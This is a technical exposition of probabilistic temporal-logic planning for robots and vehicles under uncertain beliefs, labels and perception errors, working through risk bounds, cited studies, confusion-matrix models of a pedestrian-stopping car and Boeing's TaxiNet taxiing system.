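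A planner cannot use alpha vectors for this task, because they require a convex value function and the value function here is not convex. Suppose the target is in one of two places, no more readings are possible, and the drone succeeds if its belief in either place is above 0.9. The value is 0 at a belief of 0.9 and 1 at a belief of 1, so a convex function could be at most 0.5 at 0.95, but the value there is 1. Xuan and Wang therefore use Monte Carlo tree search on pairs of beliefs and automaton states. The drone succeeded in 87 of 100 simulated runs, taking 41 steps on average. Four of the failed runs ran out of time, and Xuan and Wang attribute the other failures to randomness in the search.

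### Ten doors with the same belief

A threshold on each step's belief is not a threshold on the probability of the whole formula. Take the rule "always keep the belief in a hazard below 0.02". After one "clear" reading, the door from the first example is hazardous with probability 0.0137, so the agent may cross. Suppose it makes ten crossings, each at this belief, and crossing reveals nothing about the door. The rule holds at every step, but the overall risk depends on how the hazards are related:

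| Ten crossings | Belief in a hazard each time | Risk of ever meeting a hazard | Sum of the step risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed door | 0.0137 | 0.014 | 0.137 |
| Ten independent doors | 0.0137 | 0.13 | 0.137 |
| Ten doors, at most one of them hazardous | 0.0137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

As before, crossing the same fixed door again adds no risk. With ten independent doors, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0137)^10, or about 0.13.

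The sum in the last column is an upper bound in every case. Let E_t be the event that the agent meets a hazard at step t. Every run that meets a hazard belongs to at least one of these events, so adding up their probabilities counts each such run at least once:

Pr(a hazard at some step) ≤ Pr(E_1) + … + Pr(E_T).

This is Boole's inequality, which does not require the events to be independent. If the agent's model is correct, Pr(E_t) is the average of its belief in a hazard at step t over everything it might have observed by then. A rule that keeps this belief below δ therefore keeps the risk over T steps below Tδ. With δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.2 for ten steps, and from 50 steps on it is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. An agent that crosses independent doors forever satisfies the belief rule at every step, but its probability of satisfying G ¬hazard is 0.

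Descriptions of such rules can hide whether they limit risk at each step or over the whole run. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues describe one of their formulas as ensuring that a robot always avoids obstacles with more than 0.9 probability, but the formula limits the risk at each step. Over ten independent steps with a risk of 0.1 each, the probability of a collision would be 0.65. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) starts with a limit on the risk of violating a whole formula, but defines that risk so that the same limit applies separately to each predicate at each step.

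A planner can limit the risk of the whole run by dividing a total allowance among the steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this risk allocation and chooses the shares that minimise the plan's cost. With a total of 0.02 for ten doors, equal shares are 0.002 each. One "clear" reading per door is not enough to meet this limit, but two independent ones reduce the belief to 0.0017 per door and the sum to 0.017. However, the agent will refuse more safe doors, since both readings at a safe door are "clear" only 64% of the time. For ten crossings of one fixed door, a single reading would meet the total limit.

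Adding the collision risks at points along a path can therefore greatly overestimate the total risk. A finer time step makes this worse, because as a planner checks more points on the same path, the sum passes 1 and keeps growing. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that adding the risks treats collisions as mutually exclusive, while multiplying the chances of safety treats them as independent. Neither assumption is true in general.

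For F, the threshold can instead be too strict. The rover that samples all eight rocks without using its sensor almost always takes a good one. But each time it samples a rock, its belief that the rock is good is 0.5, so it never satisfies "eventually sample a rock that is good with probability at least 0.95".

### Requiring knowledge or requiring results

An agent with a state formula also gathers information, but only when this raises its chance of success. Sometimes the designer wants the agent to gather information anyway. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that should ask a person what they need before they go out. If clues predict when the person needs an umbrella, a robot rewarded only for bringing the right things may learn not to ask.

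They test such rules in a simulated scavenger hunt. An agent must search several rooms for a hint, go to the marker it indicates and then "guess". Guessing before it is certain counts as failure, even if the guess is right. During training, the agent learns by imitating a planner that tracks beliefs explicitly. It succeeded in more than 90% of trials, compared with at most 5% for reinforcement learning, although each method had only one training run. One reinforcement-learning agent found the hint almost every time but did not learn to use it. In buildings with 18 rooms, three times the largest number in training, the imitating agent's success rate fell to 36%. The trained agent does not compute an explicit belief, so it cannot directly check the rule it follows.

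A belief formula can also determine when the agent should stop gathering observations. If the coin agent's task were "eventually name the right coin", more flips would always improve its chances, so there would be no best time to answer. With the entropy threshold, the agent can answer once it is certain enough. The designer could also give it a stopping point by penalizing each flip, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty.

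State formulas are needed when the outcome matters, because a confident agent can be wrong. If the door sensor misses 30% of hazards instead of the assumed 10%, the agent still satisfies its belief rule, but its risk of encountering a hazard over ten independent doors is 0.34, not 0.13. A satisfaction probability computed from the same model would also be wrong. But testers who know which doors are hazardous can discover the error by counting how often the agent violates G ¬hazard. Checking the belief rule would not reveal it, because the agent never violates that rule.

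## A robot whose map may carry the wrong labels

A delivery robot can have an accurate floor plan and know exactly where it is, but not know which rooms have a parcel waiting or which corridors are blocked, so its labelling function is uncertain. The formula is again about the true labels, so the robot's chance of satisfying it depends on how likely each label is and on what the robot can find out along the way.

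### Learning the labels on arrival

*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) gives the robot a map of regions and, for each region v and property π, the probability P(v, π) that π holds there. The robot learns which properties hold in a region only when it arrives, and it observes them without error. The properties are independent of each other and are drawn again at every visit.

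These assumptions make a belief unnecessary. The model's state is a pair (v, Z), where Z is the set of properties the robot has just found in region v. If the robot takes action u, the probability of moving to (v', Z') is

P(v' | v, u) × Π P(v', π) × Π (1 − P(v', π)),

where the first product runs over the properties in Z' and the second over those not in Z'. The robot always knows its current pair, so the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose agent sees the state. Ding and colleagues join it to a specification automaton, find the accepting end components and compute the highest probability of reaching one with a linear program. This handles every LTL formula, including those that no finite run can settle.

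In the example, a robot repeatedly picks up surveillance tasks in region 13. Each task is to observe an event, in region 9 with probability 0.4 and in region 7 otherwise. The event in region 7 is present at every visit, while the one in region 9 is present with probability 0.8 at each visit. The robot must pick up tasks infinitely often and finish each one before it picks up the next. The MDP has 15 states and the automaton has 52, which gives 780 product states. After about 7 seconds, the program returned a maximum probability of 1 for satisfying this specification.

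The robot can finish with probability 1 because it can return to region 9 as often as needed. The chance of missing the event ten times in a row is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But suppose the event in region 9 is either always there, with probability 0.8, or never there. The robot eventually draws the task for region 9 and cannot finish if the event is never there, so the maximum probability of finishing is 0.8.

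### Fixed labels and redrawn labels

In a smaller example, a robot starts in a cell where A holds with probability 0.7, next to a cell where A holds with probability 0.4. The labels are independent, and the robot can always choose to move or stay.

| Formula | Fixed labels | Labels redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| F A (eventually A) | 0.82 | 1 |
| GF A (infinitely often A) | 0.82 | 1 |
| FG A (eventually always A) | 0.82 | 0 |
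| G A (always A) | 0.7 | 0 |

With fixed labels, the robot fails to satisfy F A only if neither cell has A, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Revisiting the cells doesn't change this. If the labels are redrawn at each visit, the robot eventually finds A with probability 1, because every visit is another chance. Redrawing makes FG A and G A less likely to hold, because each step is also another chance for A to fail. A planner that treats fixed labels as redrawn is therefore too optimistic about F A and too pessimistic about FG A and G A.

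Ding and colleagues consider redrawing the labels reasonable when the properties change faster than the robot travels. Their examples include congested roads, parking spaces and upload stations that other users may occupy. Redrawing is a poor model of a fixed property, such as which room is the kitchen. They left the cases in between, where a label's current value carries information about its future value, for later work.

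Fixed labels are harder to plan with because the planner must keep a record of what the robot has found. Even if the robot reads every cell correctly on arrival, the record must list each cell as either unvisited or having one of 2^k label sets, where k is the number of propositions. There are therefore (2^k + 1)^n possible records for n cells. With 100 cells and two propositions, that is 5^100, or about 10^70, whereas the MDP of Ding and colleagues would need at most 400 states.

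### Why planners rarely track every possible map

If the sensors can also err, the general solution is the POMDP described earlier, whose hidden state includes one of up to 2^(nk) possible maps.

Updating the belief can take little computation. If the labels are independent at the start, the robot knows its position, each reading is about one label, and reading errors are independent, then the labels stay independent after every reading. The robot can then store its exact belief as one probability per cell and proposition, or 200 numbers for 100 cells and two propositions. Planning takes much more computation, because the best action can depend on all 200 numbers and on how future readings might change them.

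Hashimoto, Tsumagari and Ushio (2021), in *Collaborative rover-copter path planning and exploration with temporal logic specifications*, measured this growth by comparing their planner with an earlier one whose state includes the belief about every cell. The task was to reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

| Cells | Earlier planner (seconds) | Planner without label beliefs in its state (seconds) |
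|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 86.02 | 0.13 |
| 15 | out of memory | 0.22 |
| 100 | out of memory | 20.35 |

The number of uncertain labels matters more here than the size of the map. The earlier planner handled 100 cells in its original tests, where only five or eight regions had uncertain labels. SARSOP could also handle the rover problem with eight rocks of unknown quality.

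### One belief per cell and property

In the study by Hashimoto and colleagues, a rover carries out the mission and a helicopter scouts for it. Each sensor reports whether a cell has a particular property. The report is correct with probability β, which decreases as the sensor gets farther from the cell and reaches 0.5 at the edge of its range. In the simulation, the helicopter's obstacle sensor is correct with probability 0.9 directly above a cell, 0.725 from two cells away and 0.5 from four.

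By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from such a sensor multiplies the odds that the property holds by β/(1 − β), and a "no" divides them by the same factor. At β = 0.9 the factor is 9, so two "yes" answers raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.988, while a "yes" followed by a "no" leaves the belief unchanged.

The copter scores each cell by the total entropy of its beliefs about that cell, plus a weighted bonus if the cell is on the rover's planned route. It then either moves to the highest-scoring neighbouring cell or flies to the highest-scoring cell on the whole map. After five copter steps, the rover recomputes its plan from the updated beliefs and follows it for three steps.

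The test map had 100 cells, four kinds of target and some obstacles. The rover had to find A, or B and then C, or C and then D, without hitting an obstacle. It completed 62 of 100 missions within 300 steps when the copter chose among neighbouring cells, and 71 when it chose from the whole map. With 100 runs each, a difference of nine could easily be chance. Choosing from the whole map also took about ten times as long to compute. Hashimoto and colleagues counted a mission as complete once the planner's belief in success exceeded 0.98, so the counts measure how often the belief passed that threshold, not how often the rover succeeded.

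That confidence can be too high, because the planner's state contains only the rover's position and the automaton's progress. It doesn't record labels, so the planner treats each step in a cell as a new draw from the belief. In one of the paper's small examples, A holds in a cell with probability 0.1. The planner computes a probability above 0.98 that waiting there for 38 steps satisfies "eventually A", although the real probability is still 0.1. Frequent replanning limits this error because the simulated rover reads its own cell correctly. If A is false there, a single reading would bring the belief to 0 and change the plan.

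Storing a separate belief for each cell also loses information when labels depend on each other. Suppose a building has exactly one charging dock, in one of four rooms. A robot that gives each room an independent probability of 0.25 computes only a 0.68 chance that any room has a dock. After finding no dock in three rooms, it still gives the fourth a probability of 0.25, even though the dock must be there.

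Hashimoto and colleagues prove that all the beliefs converge to the true labels, but only if the copter ignores the rover's route, both vehicles carry every sensor, and each sensor reads only the cell it is in. None of these conditions held in the simulation. The theorem also does not rule out collisions before the beliefs converge, and the paper lists a guarantee of obstacle avoidance as future work.

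### Objects of uncertain class and position

A camera-based map usually contains objects, not labelled cells. Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, assume known walls and a set of fixed landmarks. Each landmark has a Gaussian distribution over its position and a separate distribution over its class, such as person, car or pole. Their propositions are threshold predicates, as in the logics about beliefs. "Near a person" holds when

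max over landmarks i of Pr(landmark i is within distance r) × Pr(landmark i is a person) ≥ 1 − δ.

They avoid a POMDP by planning a fixed sequence of actions. They can predict how measurements will shrink the uncertainty about a landmark's position, because under their linear and Gaussian assumptions this depends only on where the robots go. They cannot predict what the classifier will output for images not yet taken, so class probabilities stay constant throughout the plan.

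A robot can therefore plan to fly closer to locate an object, but not to identify it. Suppose the only object that might be a person has a 0.7 probability of being one, and the threshold is 0.8. No plan can satisfy "near a person", even if one look from nearby would show whether the object is a person. In such cases, Kantaros and colleagues have the robots explore until they have enough information to plan again.

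Predicting position uncertainty helped the planner find a path in 4.8 seconds on a map with uncertain positions, where an earlier method that kept the whole map fixed during planning found none. Guided sampling also lets the planner scale to large teams. It found a first path for 100 robots and 30 landmarks in about 38 minutes, or 21 minutes with faster robots.

In a simulated city, a drone had to reach a person without coming near a pole first. Its initial map put both landmarks about five metres from their true positions and gave "person" as the pole's most likely class. The drone set off towards the pole, revised its belief as it got closer, and went to the real person instead. It replanned five times. It never had to replan when the initial map had the right classes and positions correct to within a metre.

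The formula in this test has the negation problem described in the previous section. With δ = 0.2, it accepts a plan with a 0.79 chance of coming within 0.2 metres of a pole. Taking the maximum over landmarks makes this worse. If three nearby landmarks each have an independent 0.5 chance of being a pole within that distance, the chance that at least one is a pole is 0.875, but the predicate "near a pole" is still false because the maximum is only 0.5.

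Kantaros and colleagues prove that if a satisfying plan exists for the current map, their algorithm eventually finds it, and that its plans approach the lowest possible cost. They do not guarantee that a plan will still exist when the robots need to replan. The mission ends when the predicates hold for the robots' beliefs, so the drone may not have reached a real person.

### Replanning around a wrong label

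Taheri and Aksaray do guarantee the true outcome, but they need stronger assumptions about the sensors. The exact sensing mentioned earlier must cover at least the adjacent cells, moves must always succeed, and a finite run must be able to complete the task.

Their planner gives a reward of −β for each step (β here is the step penalty, not the sensor accuracy above), 0 once the task is complete, and −β/(1 − γ) for a violation, where γ is the discount factor. A run that never finishes also has a total reward of −β/(1 − γ), the sum of −β over infinitely many discounted steps. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, a run that violates the formula or never finishes has a total reward of −100, while one that finishes in ten steps has a total of about −9.6. Any plan with an expected total reward above −100 therefore has some chance of success.

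Under these rewards, a five-step plan that succeeds with probability 0.96 has a higher expected reward than a ten-step plan that always succeeds, so maximising the expected reward does not necessarily maximise the probability of success. This does no harm when the sensors are exact, because the robot sees a forbidden label before entering the cell and replans. If the sensors make mistakes, however, the preference for shorter plans could lead the robot to violate the specification.

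The robot replans whenever it reads a label that was not already certain. Under the optimal plan, it either completes the task or reads at least one unknown label. The number of unknown labels is finite, so eventually the robot either finishes or knows every label on its way and can follow an ordinary path to the goal. The proof also assumes that at every point in the mission, some plan has a non-zero chance of success. This rules out dead ends and initial beliefs that give zero probability to the only place that has a needed label.

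The main test used 500 random six-by-six maps with the same initial beliefs. The robot had to pick something up and then deliver it.

| Method | Maps completed | Mean path length | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and Aksaray | 500 | 9.75 | 9.0 | 3.73 |
| Earlier method, planned once in advance | 139 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Earlier method with belief updates and replanning | 500 | 10.67 | 8.5 | 5.43 |

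The earlier method assumes labels can appear and disappear, so if the robot arrives and finds no pick-up point, it waits for one. When labels are fixed, it waits forever, which happened on 361 of the 500 maps. Belief updates and replanning alone were enough to fix this, so the advantage of the new planner itself is smaller. Its paths are 9% shorter on average, mostly because it avoids very long searches, but its median path is slightly longer.

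The newer method is also faster when many labels are uncertain. With three propositions and 400 cells whose labels were all uncertain, it computed a policy in 0.83 seconds, compared with 44.4 seconds for the earlier method with updates. The earlier method stores one of eight label sets in each state, which makes its product model eight times as large. Taheri and Aksaray also flew a small drone that identified places by printed machine-readable tags. These tags make it plausible to assume exact sensing, but ordinary objects don't have them.

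### Choosing readings for their value to the task

A robot with limited time must also decide which labels to check. If its sensors are more reliable at short range, as in the study by Hashimoto and colleagues, it can also choose where to check each label from.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example has time to visit only one of its two cells, but can first take one reading, from a distance, of the cell that has A with probability 0.7. Without the reading, it goes to that cell and succeeds with probability 0.7. A perfect reading raises this to 0.82, because the robot can switch to the other cell when the first has no A. A reading that is correct with probability 0.8 raises it only to 0.712. A reading that is correct with probability 0.75 doesn't help, because even after "no A" the first cell has A with probability 0.44, which is still above the other cell's 0.4, so the robot goes to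 the first cell either way.

The worthless reading still lowers the expected entropy of the belief, so a robot that chose readings by entropy alone might take it. It might also check a cell with a belief of 0.5 that it has no time to reach. The copter's bonus for cells on the rover's route roughly corrects for this by directing the copter to relevant cells, but it does not compute whether a reading could change the rover's plan.

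A POMDP that includes sensing actions values readings correctly by itself. As Shi and colleagues recount, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019) gave such an agent a limited budget for gathering information and proved that a greedy policy comes close to the optimum. Shi and colleagues themselves treat information as a second goal. They minimise

H(Z | Y) − α Pr(task satisfied),

where Z is a hidden fact that the agent wants to know, Y is everything it has done and observed, and α sets the weight of the task. They adjust the policy's parameters step by step in the direction that improves this sum, which leads only to a local optimum.

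In the experiment, the hidden fact is a ground robot's type, which stays fixed during the run, like a label on a map. The robot is equally likely to be ordinary or hostile. A drone moves on the same six-node graph as the robot and detects it with probability 0.9 when both are on the same node. Within five steps, the drone must visit node 2 if the robot is ordinary and intercept the robot if it is hostile. The drone's policy uses only its last two observations.

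The trained policy completed the task with probability 0.468, and the remaining entropy about the robot's type was 0.127, where 0 would mean certainty. When the two types of robot headed for different nodes, which made their movements easier to tell apart, the probability of success was 0.501 and the entropy was 0.056. Shi and colleagues report no policy trained without the entropy term, so the experiment does not show how much, if at all, seeking the extra information lowers the drone's chance of completing the task.

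One set of figures is also inconsistent. Shi and colleagues report that the first policy succeeds with probability 0.667 when the robot is always ordinary, 0.852 when it is always hostile, and 0.468 when the two types are equally likely. They explain that the drone can identify the type more easily in the first two cases. But the policy is the same in all three cases and responds only to observations, so its success probability when the types are equally likely must be the average of the first two figures, about 0.76.

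## A car that may misclassify a pedestrian

The robots in the previous section kept a belief about each uncertain label and revised it. In a simpler design, the perception system reports one class, such as "pedestrian", and the controller acts as if the report were correct. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) showed how to use the error rates of such a perception system to calculate the probability that the whole system satisfies its specification.

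### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Their car drives along 65 road cells towards a sidewalk next to cell 57. On the sidewalk there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this stays the same for the whole run. The car has three requirements:

- If there is a pedestrian, stop at cell 56.
- If there is no pedestrian, do not stop at cell 56.
- Never stop at an earlier cell.

Each becomes an "always" formula over the car's position, its speed and the true class. (The printed formula for the third requirement includes cell 56 by mistake, which would forbid the stop that the first one demands.)

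At every step the classifier reports a class. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each report for each true class. Badithela and colleagues use illustrative numbers:

| Report | True class: pedestrian | True class: object | True class: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

In each step, the car moves forward a number of cells equal to its current speed, and it can change that speed by at most 1. When the report is "empty", the controller speeds the car up until it reaches its maximum speed. When the report is "object", the controller slows the car to speed 1 and keeps it there. When the report is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan that would satisfy all three requirements if the reports were always right.

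The classifier is the only source of chance, so the probability of moving from one car state s to another state s' is the total probability of the reports that cause that move:

Pr(s' | s) = Σ C(y, x),

where x is the true class, C(y, x) is the matrix entry for report y, and the sum runs over the reports y that make the controller take the car from s to s'. Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car must brake from speed 5. Both "pedestrian" and "object" bring it to speed 4, so that move has probability 12/15. With probability 3/15 the report is "empty" and the car speeds up to 6. In the last cell before the stop, at speed 1, the same reports have different effects. Only "pedestrian" stops the car, with probability 10/15.

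Doing this for every car state gives one Markov chain for each true class, a model with transition probabilities but no choices left to make. With 65 cells and speeds from 0 to 10, each chain has 715 states, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula. If we know how often each class occurs, we can use those frequencies to weight an average of the three results. This is a POMDP under a policy that uses only the latest observation, so the car does not need a belief.

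### The same error rates at different speeds

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts in cell 1 at speed 10. If it brakes at every step it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly at cell 56, so it has no room for a single wrong "empty". The first nine reports may be "pedestrian" or "object", since both make it brake, but the tenth must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping is

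(12/15)^9 × (10/15) ≈ 0.089.

The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times the correct value. The correction changes the meaning of the example, because the car then fails to stop about 91% of the time.

A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in one step, so only the classifier's last report matters. The car stops with probability 10/15, or 0.67, so its violation risk is 0.33. The fast car uses the same classifier, but its violation risk is 0.91.

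Across the tests by Badithela and colleagues, the probability of stopping for a pedestrian falls as the initial speed rises, apart from a slight increase between 9 and 10 when the maximum speed is 10. The probability also tends to be lower for higher maximum speeds. But for a car that starts at speed 1, raising the maximum beyond 3 makes no visible difference, because the car would need several false "empty" reports in a row to get that fast.

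When there is no pedestrian, a faster car is less likely to stop by mistake. With an object on the sidewalk, a car limited to speed 1 avoids a needless stop with probability 13/15 (about 0.87), the lowest probability among all the maximum speeds. The car does better when the sidewalk is empty, because correct "object" reports slow it down and fewer errors are enough to stop a slow car.

The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. Suppose there is a pedestrian, the car is moving at speed 1, its maximum speed is at least 2, and the pedestrian plan holds it at speed 1 until the last cell. The transition rule then gives the following probabilities that the car will stop at cell 56, for each report it could receive now.

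| Cells left to cell 56 | After "pedestrian" | After "object" | After "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A false "empty" hardly matters five cells away. Four cells away it helps, because the car covers the remaining three cells in two steps and needs fewer correct reports. From three cells away onward, a false "empty" makes a correct stop impossible. A false "object" is harmless until the last cell, where it is as bad as a false "empty". The classifier's overall accuracy doesn't reflect these differences.

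In all these figures, a run counts as a success once the car has stopped. Read literally, the first requirement also forbids the car from driving on while the pedestrian is there. If the car set off again at the first wrong report, it would remain stopped for ten more steps with probability (10/15)^10, or 0.017, and forever with probability 0.

### Precision against recall

Engineers often describe a classifier by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the classifier reports as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are correct. Lowering the classifier's threshold for reporting a pedestrian usually raises recall and lowers precision.

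Badithela and colleagues built a confusion matrix for each of several precision and recall pairs, treating the three classes as equally common, and tested them on a car with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian and also more likely to stop without one. For a car limited to speed 1, their construction gives simple numbers, since only one report matters:

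| Recall | Precision | Fails to stop for a pedestrian | Stops without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Neither classifier is better on both requirements, so a designer has to decide how much each violation matters. Combining the requirements into one formula hides that decision. Suppose a pedestrian is present on only one approach in a hundred. The overall violation risk is then 0.19 with the first classifier and 0.04 with the second, so maximising the satisfaction probability selects the second, even though it misses three times as many pedestrians. This happens because the formula counts a needless stop and a failure to stop for a person as equally bad, and the car has far more chances to stop needlessly. Computing a separate probability for each requirement lets the designer weigh the two violations differently.

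### Matrices that account for distance and groups

A single confusion matrix averages over near and far objects, although detectors usually do better at short range. It also counts every pedestrian separately, although a car needs to detect only one person in a group to know that it should stop. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) addresses both problems. It builds a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance, and the chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance. It also introduces matrices whose classes are sets of atomic propositions, such as "there is a pedestrian", so each image counts once per distance band, however many people it contains.

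They measured the rates by running YOLOv3, an older object detector, on front-camera images from 85 scenes of the nuScenes driving dataset. Within ten metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. Among the 81 images with pedestrians but no other objects in that range, it detected a pedestrian in 22, or 27%. In another 20 images with both pedestrians and other objects, it never detected both.

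Using the distance bands roughly doubled the satisfaction probability at low speeds. This fits the earlier examples, in which a slow car depends mostly on its last few reports, which it makes at close range. Counting groups raised the probability further, but it was still only around 20% for a maximum speed of 1. Badithela and colleagues attribute this partly to the detector, which relied on a single camera and had not been trained on nuScenes. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the satisfaction probability came close to 1 only when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

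They describe the new matrices as less conservative, but a higher number is more accurate only if the matrix suits the situation. The 27% combines images of one person with images of several, so it is probably too high for a person standing alone. The rates are also uncertain because they come from so few images.

The measured matrix cannot be used to test the requirement not to stop at an empty sidewalk. The method ignores detections that match no annotated object, so all 2,722 empty images count as correct and the false-alarm rate is zero by construction. As printed, the 2023 formula for stopping only forbids the car from moving while it is in the cell before the crosswalk, so a car fast enough to jump over that cell satisfies it. The 2021 version did not have this gap.

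### When one cause spoils several frames

In both versions of the chain, each report is independent of the others given the true class and, in the later version, the distance. The 2023 paper leaves tracking, which combines detections across frames, to future work. Suppose a car uses a very simple form of tracking and stops if the classifier reports a pedestrian in at least one of five frames. With the matrix above, the classifier misses a pedestrian in a third of frames. If the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in all five frames with probability (1/3)^5, or about 0.004. If one cause, such as a parked van, determines the result in all five, that probability is 0.33.

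Correlation can also lower a risk. The table compares independent reports with the extreme case in which every report in a run is the same.

| Violation | Independent reports | Identical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Five-frame rule misses a pedestrian | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Five-frame rule stops at an empty sidewalk | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Car starting at speed 10 fails to stop for a pedestrian | 0.91 | 0.33 |

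The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten acceptable reports in a row, and it is more likely to get them if one correct report guarantees the rest than if the reports are independent. The five-frame rule needs only one correct report, so assuming independence makes it look safe. The independence assumption can therefore be either optimistic or cautious.

Real detection errors persist across frames, and some of their causes are common at crossings. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors and found that hiding any body joint raised the miss rate. In one test setting, the average increase was about 21 percentage points for the knees, hips and ankles, which parked cars often hide. The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together, a posture that is typical of someone waiting to cross and may last for many frames.

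*Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average detection probability of 0.529 for people in street videos from the MOT-17 tracking benchmark. The probability depended on how much of the person was visible past other people, so the paper lists a constant detection probability among the assumptions that do not fit the data. Visibility usually changes gradually, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely.

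Some errors last for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a real vehicle in the car's own lane that the detector failed to match for about 16 seconds, and a phantom object that a tracker followed for 19 seconds. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often such errors happen. Kaul and colleagues also found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for serious consequences, which fits the finding that an error's effect depends on where and when it occurs.

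Attempts to predict misses provide further evidence. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise from a detector's internal activity when the detector was missing at least one road user. They scored the monitor by the probability that it ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored 0.692 for the current frame and 0.668 for a frame 2.5 seconds later. If misses were independent and equally likely in every frame, nothing could predict them. However, crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and last for several seconds, so the result does not prove that the detector kept missing the same object.

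Other misses occur when a detector loses an object for only a moment. *Albireo* (2026) bridges this "detector flicker" by keeping a recently confident detection for up to two frames. In pilot tests, keeping detections for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

Longer gaps are much harder to bridge. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared seven trackers on the same detections, taken from recordings by a robot moving among pedestrians. In gaps that lasted at least a second, the best tracker kept a correct position and identity for the full second in 45% of cases, and five of the seven did so in fewer than 1%. At ten frames per second, a one-second gap is ten misses in a row. If misses were independent with probability one third, ten in a row from a given frame would occur only about once in 59,000 tries.

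A tracker also helps only after the detector has found the pedestrian. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Estimating the probability of such a 14-miss run from a per-frame miss rate requires an assumption about how misses cluster. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short enough.

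As with the glare on the door, the state has to include whatever causes persistent errors. Suppose something partly hides the pedestrian throughout one approach in four. The classifier then misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames, compared with 14.4% in the other approaches, so the average is still one third. Even if the frames are independent within each approach, the five-frame rule now misses the pedestrian with probability

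0.25 × 0.9^5 + 0.75 × 0.144^5 ≈ 0.15,

about 36 times the figure for a constant miss rate. The distance bands already divide the data in this way, and visibility needs the same treatment, with a separate confusion matrix for each level. If visibility can change during the approach, the chain also needs the probability of each change, which developers can estimate from video with annotations for each person in successive frames but not from a shuffled set of single images.

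## An aircraft that steers by a neural network's estimate of its position

Boeing uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, in an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. The network takes a camera image of the taxiway and estimates the plane's offset (its distance from the centre line in metres) and its heading (its angle to the line in degrees). A controller uses these two estimates to steer the plane.

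Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely this system is to break either of two safety rules. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway. It must also never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to steer back.

### Replacing the camera and the network

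The same position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and the camera, and nobody can write down their distribution. But the controller responds only to the reported offset and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replace the camera and the network with a single perception model α, where α(s, s') is the probability that the network reports state s' when the plane's true state is s. They estimate these probabilities by counting reports on 11,108 labelled images in a confusion matrix, as Badithela and colleagues did for the car. The model's size depends on the number of states, not on the size of the network.

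To keep the number of states small, they divide the offset into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide (far left, left, centre, right and far right). They divide the heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 12 degrees on either side. This gives 15 states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also has 15 states in the simulated taxiway where it tests a shield, a component that blocks risky actions.

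The network's reports of the heading are much less reliable for some headings than for others:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

The controller then picks an action from the two reports:

| Reported offset | Reported heading left | Reported heading straight | Reported heading right |
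|---|---|---|---|
| left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| right or far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

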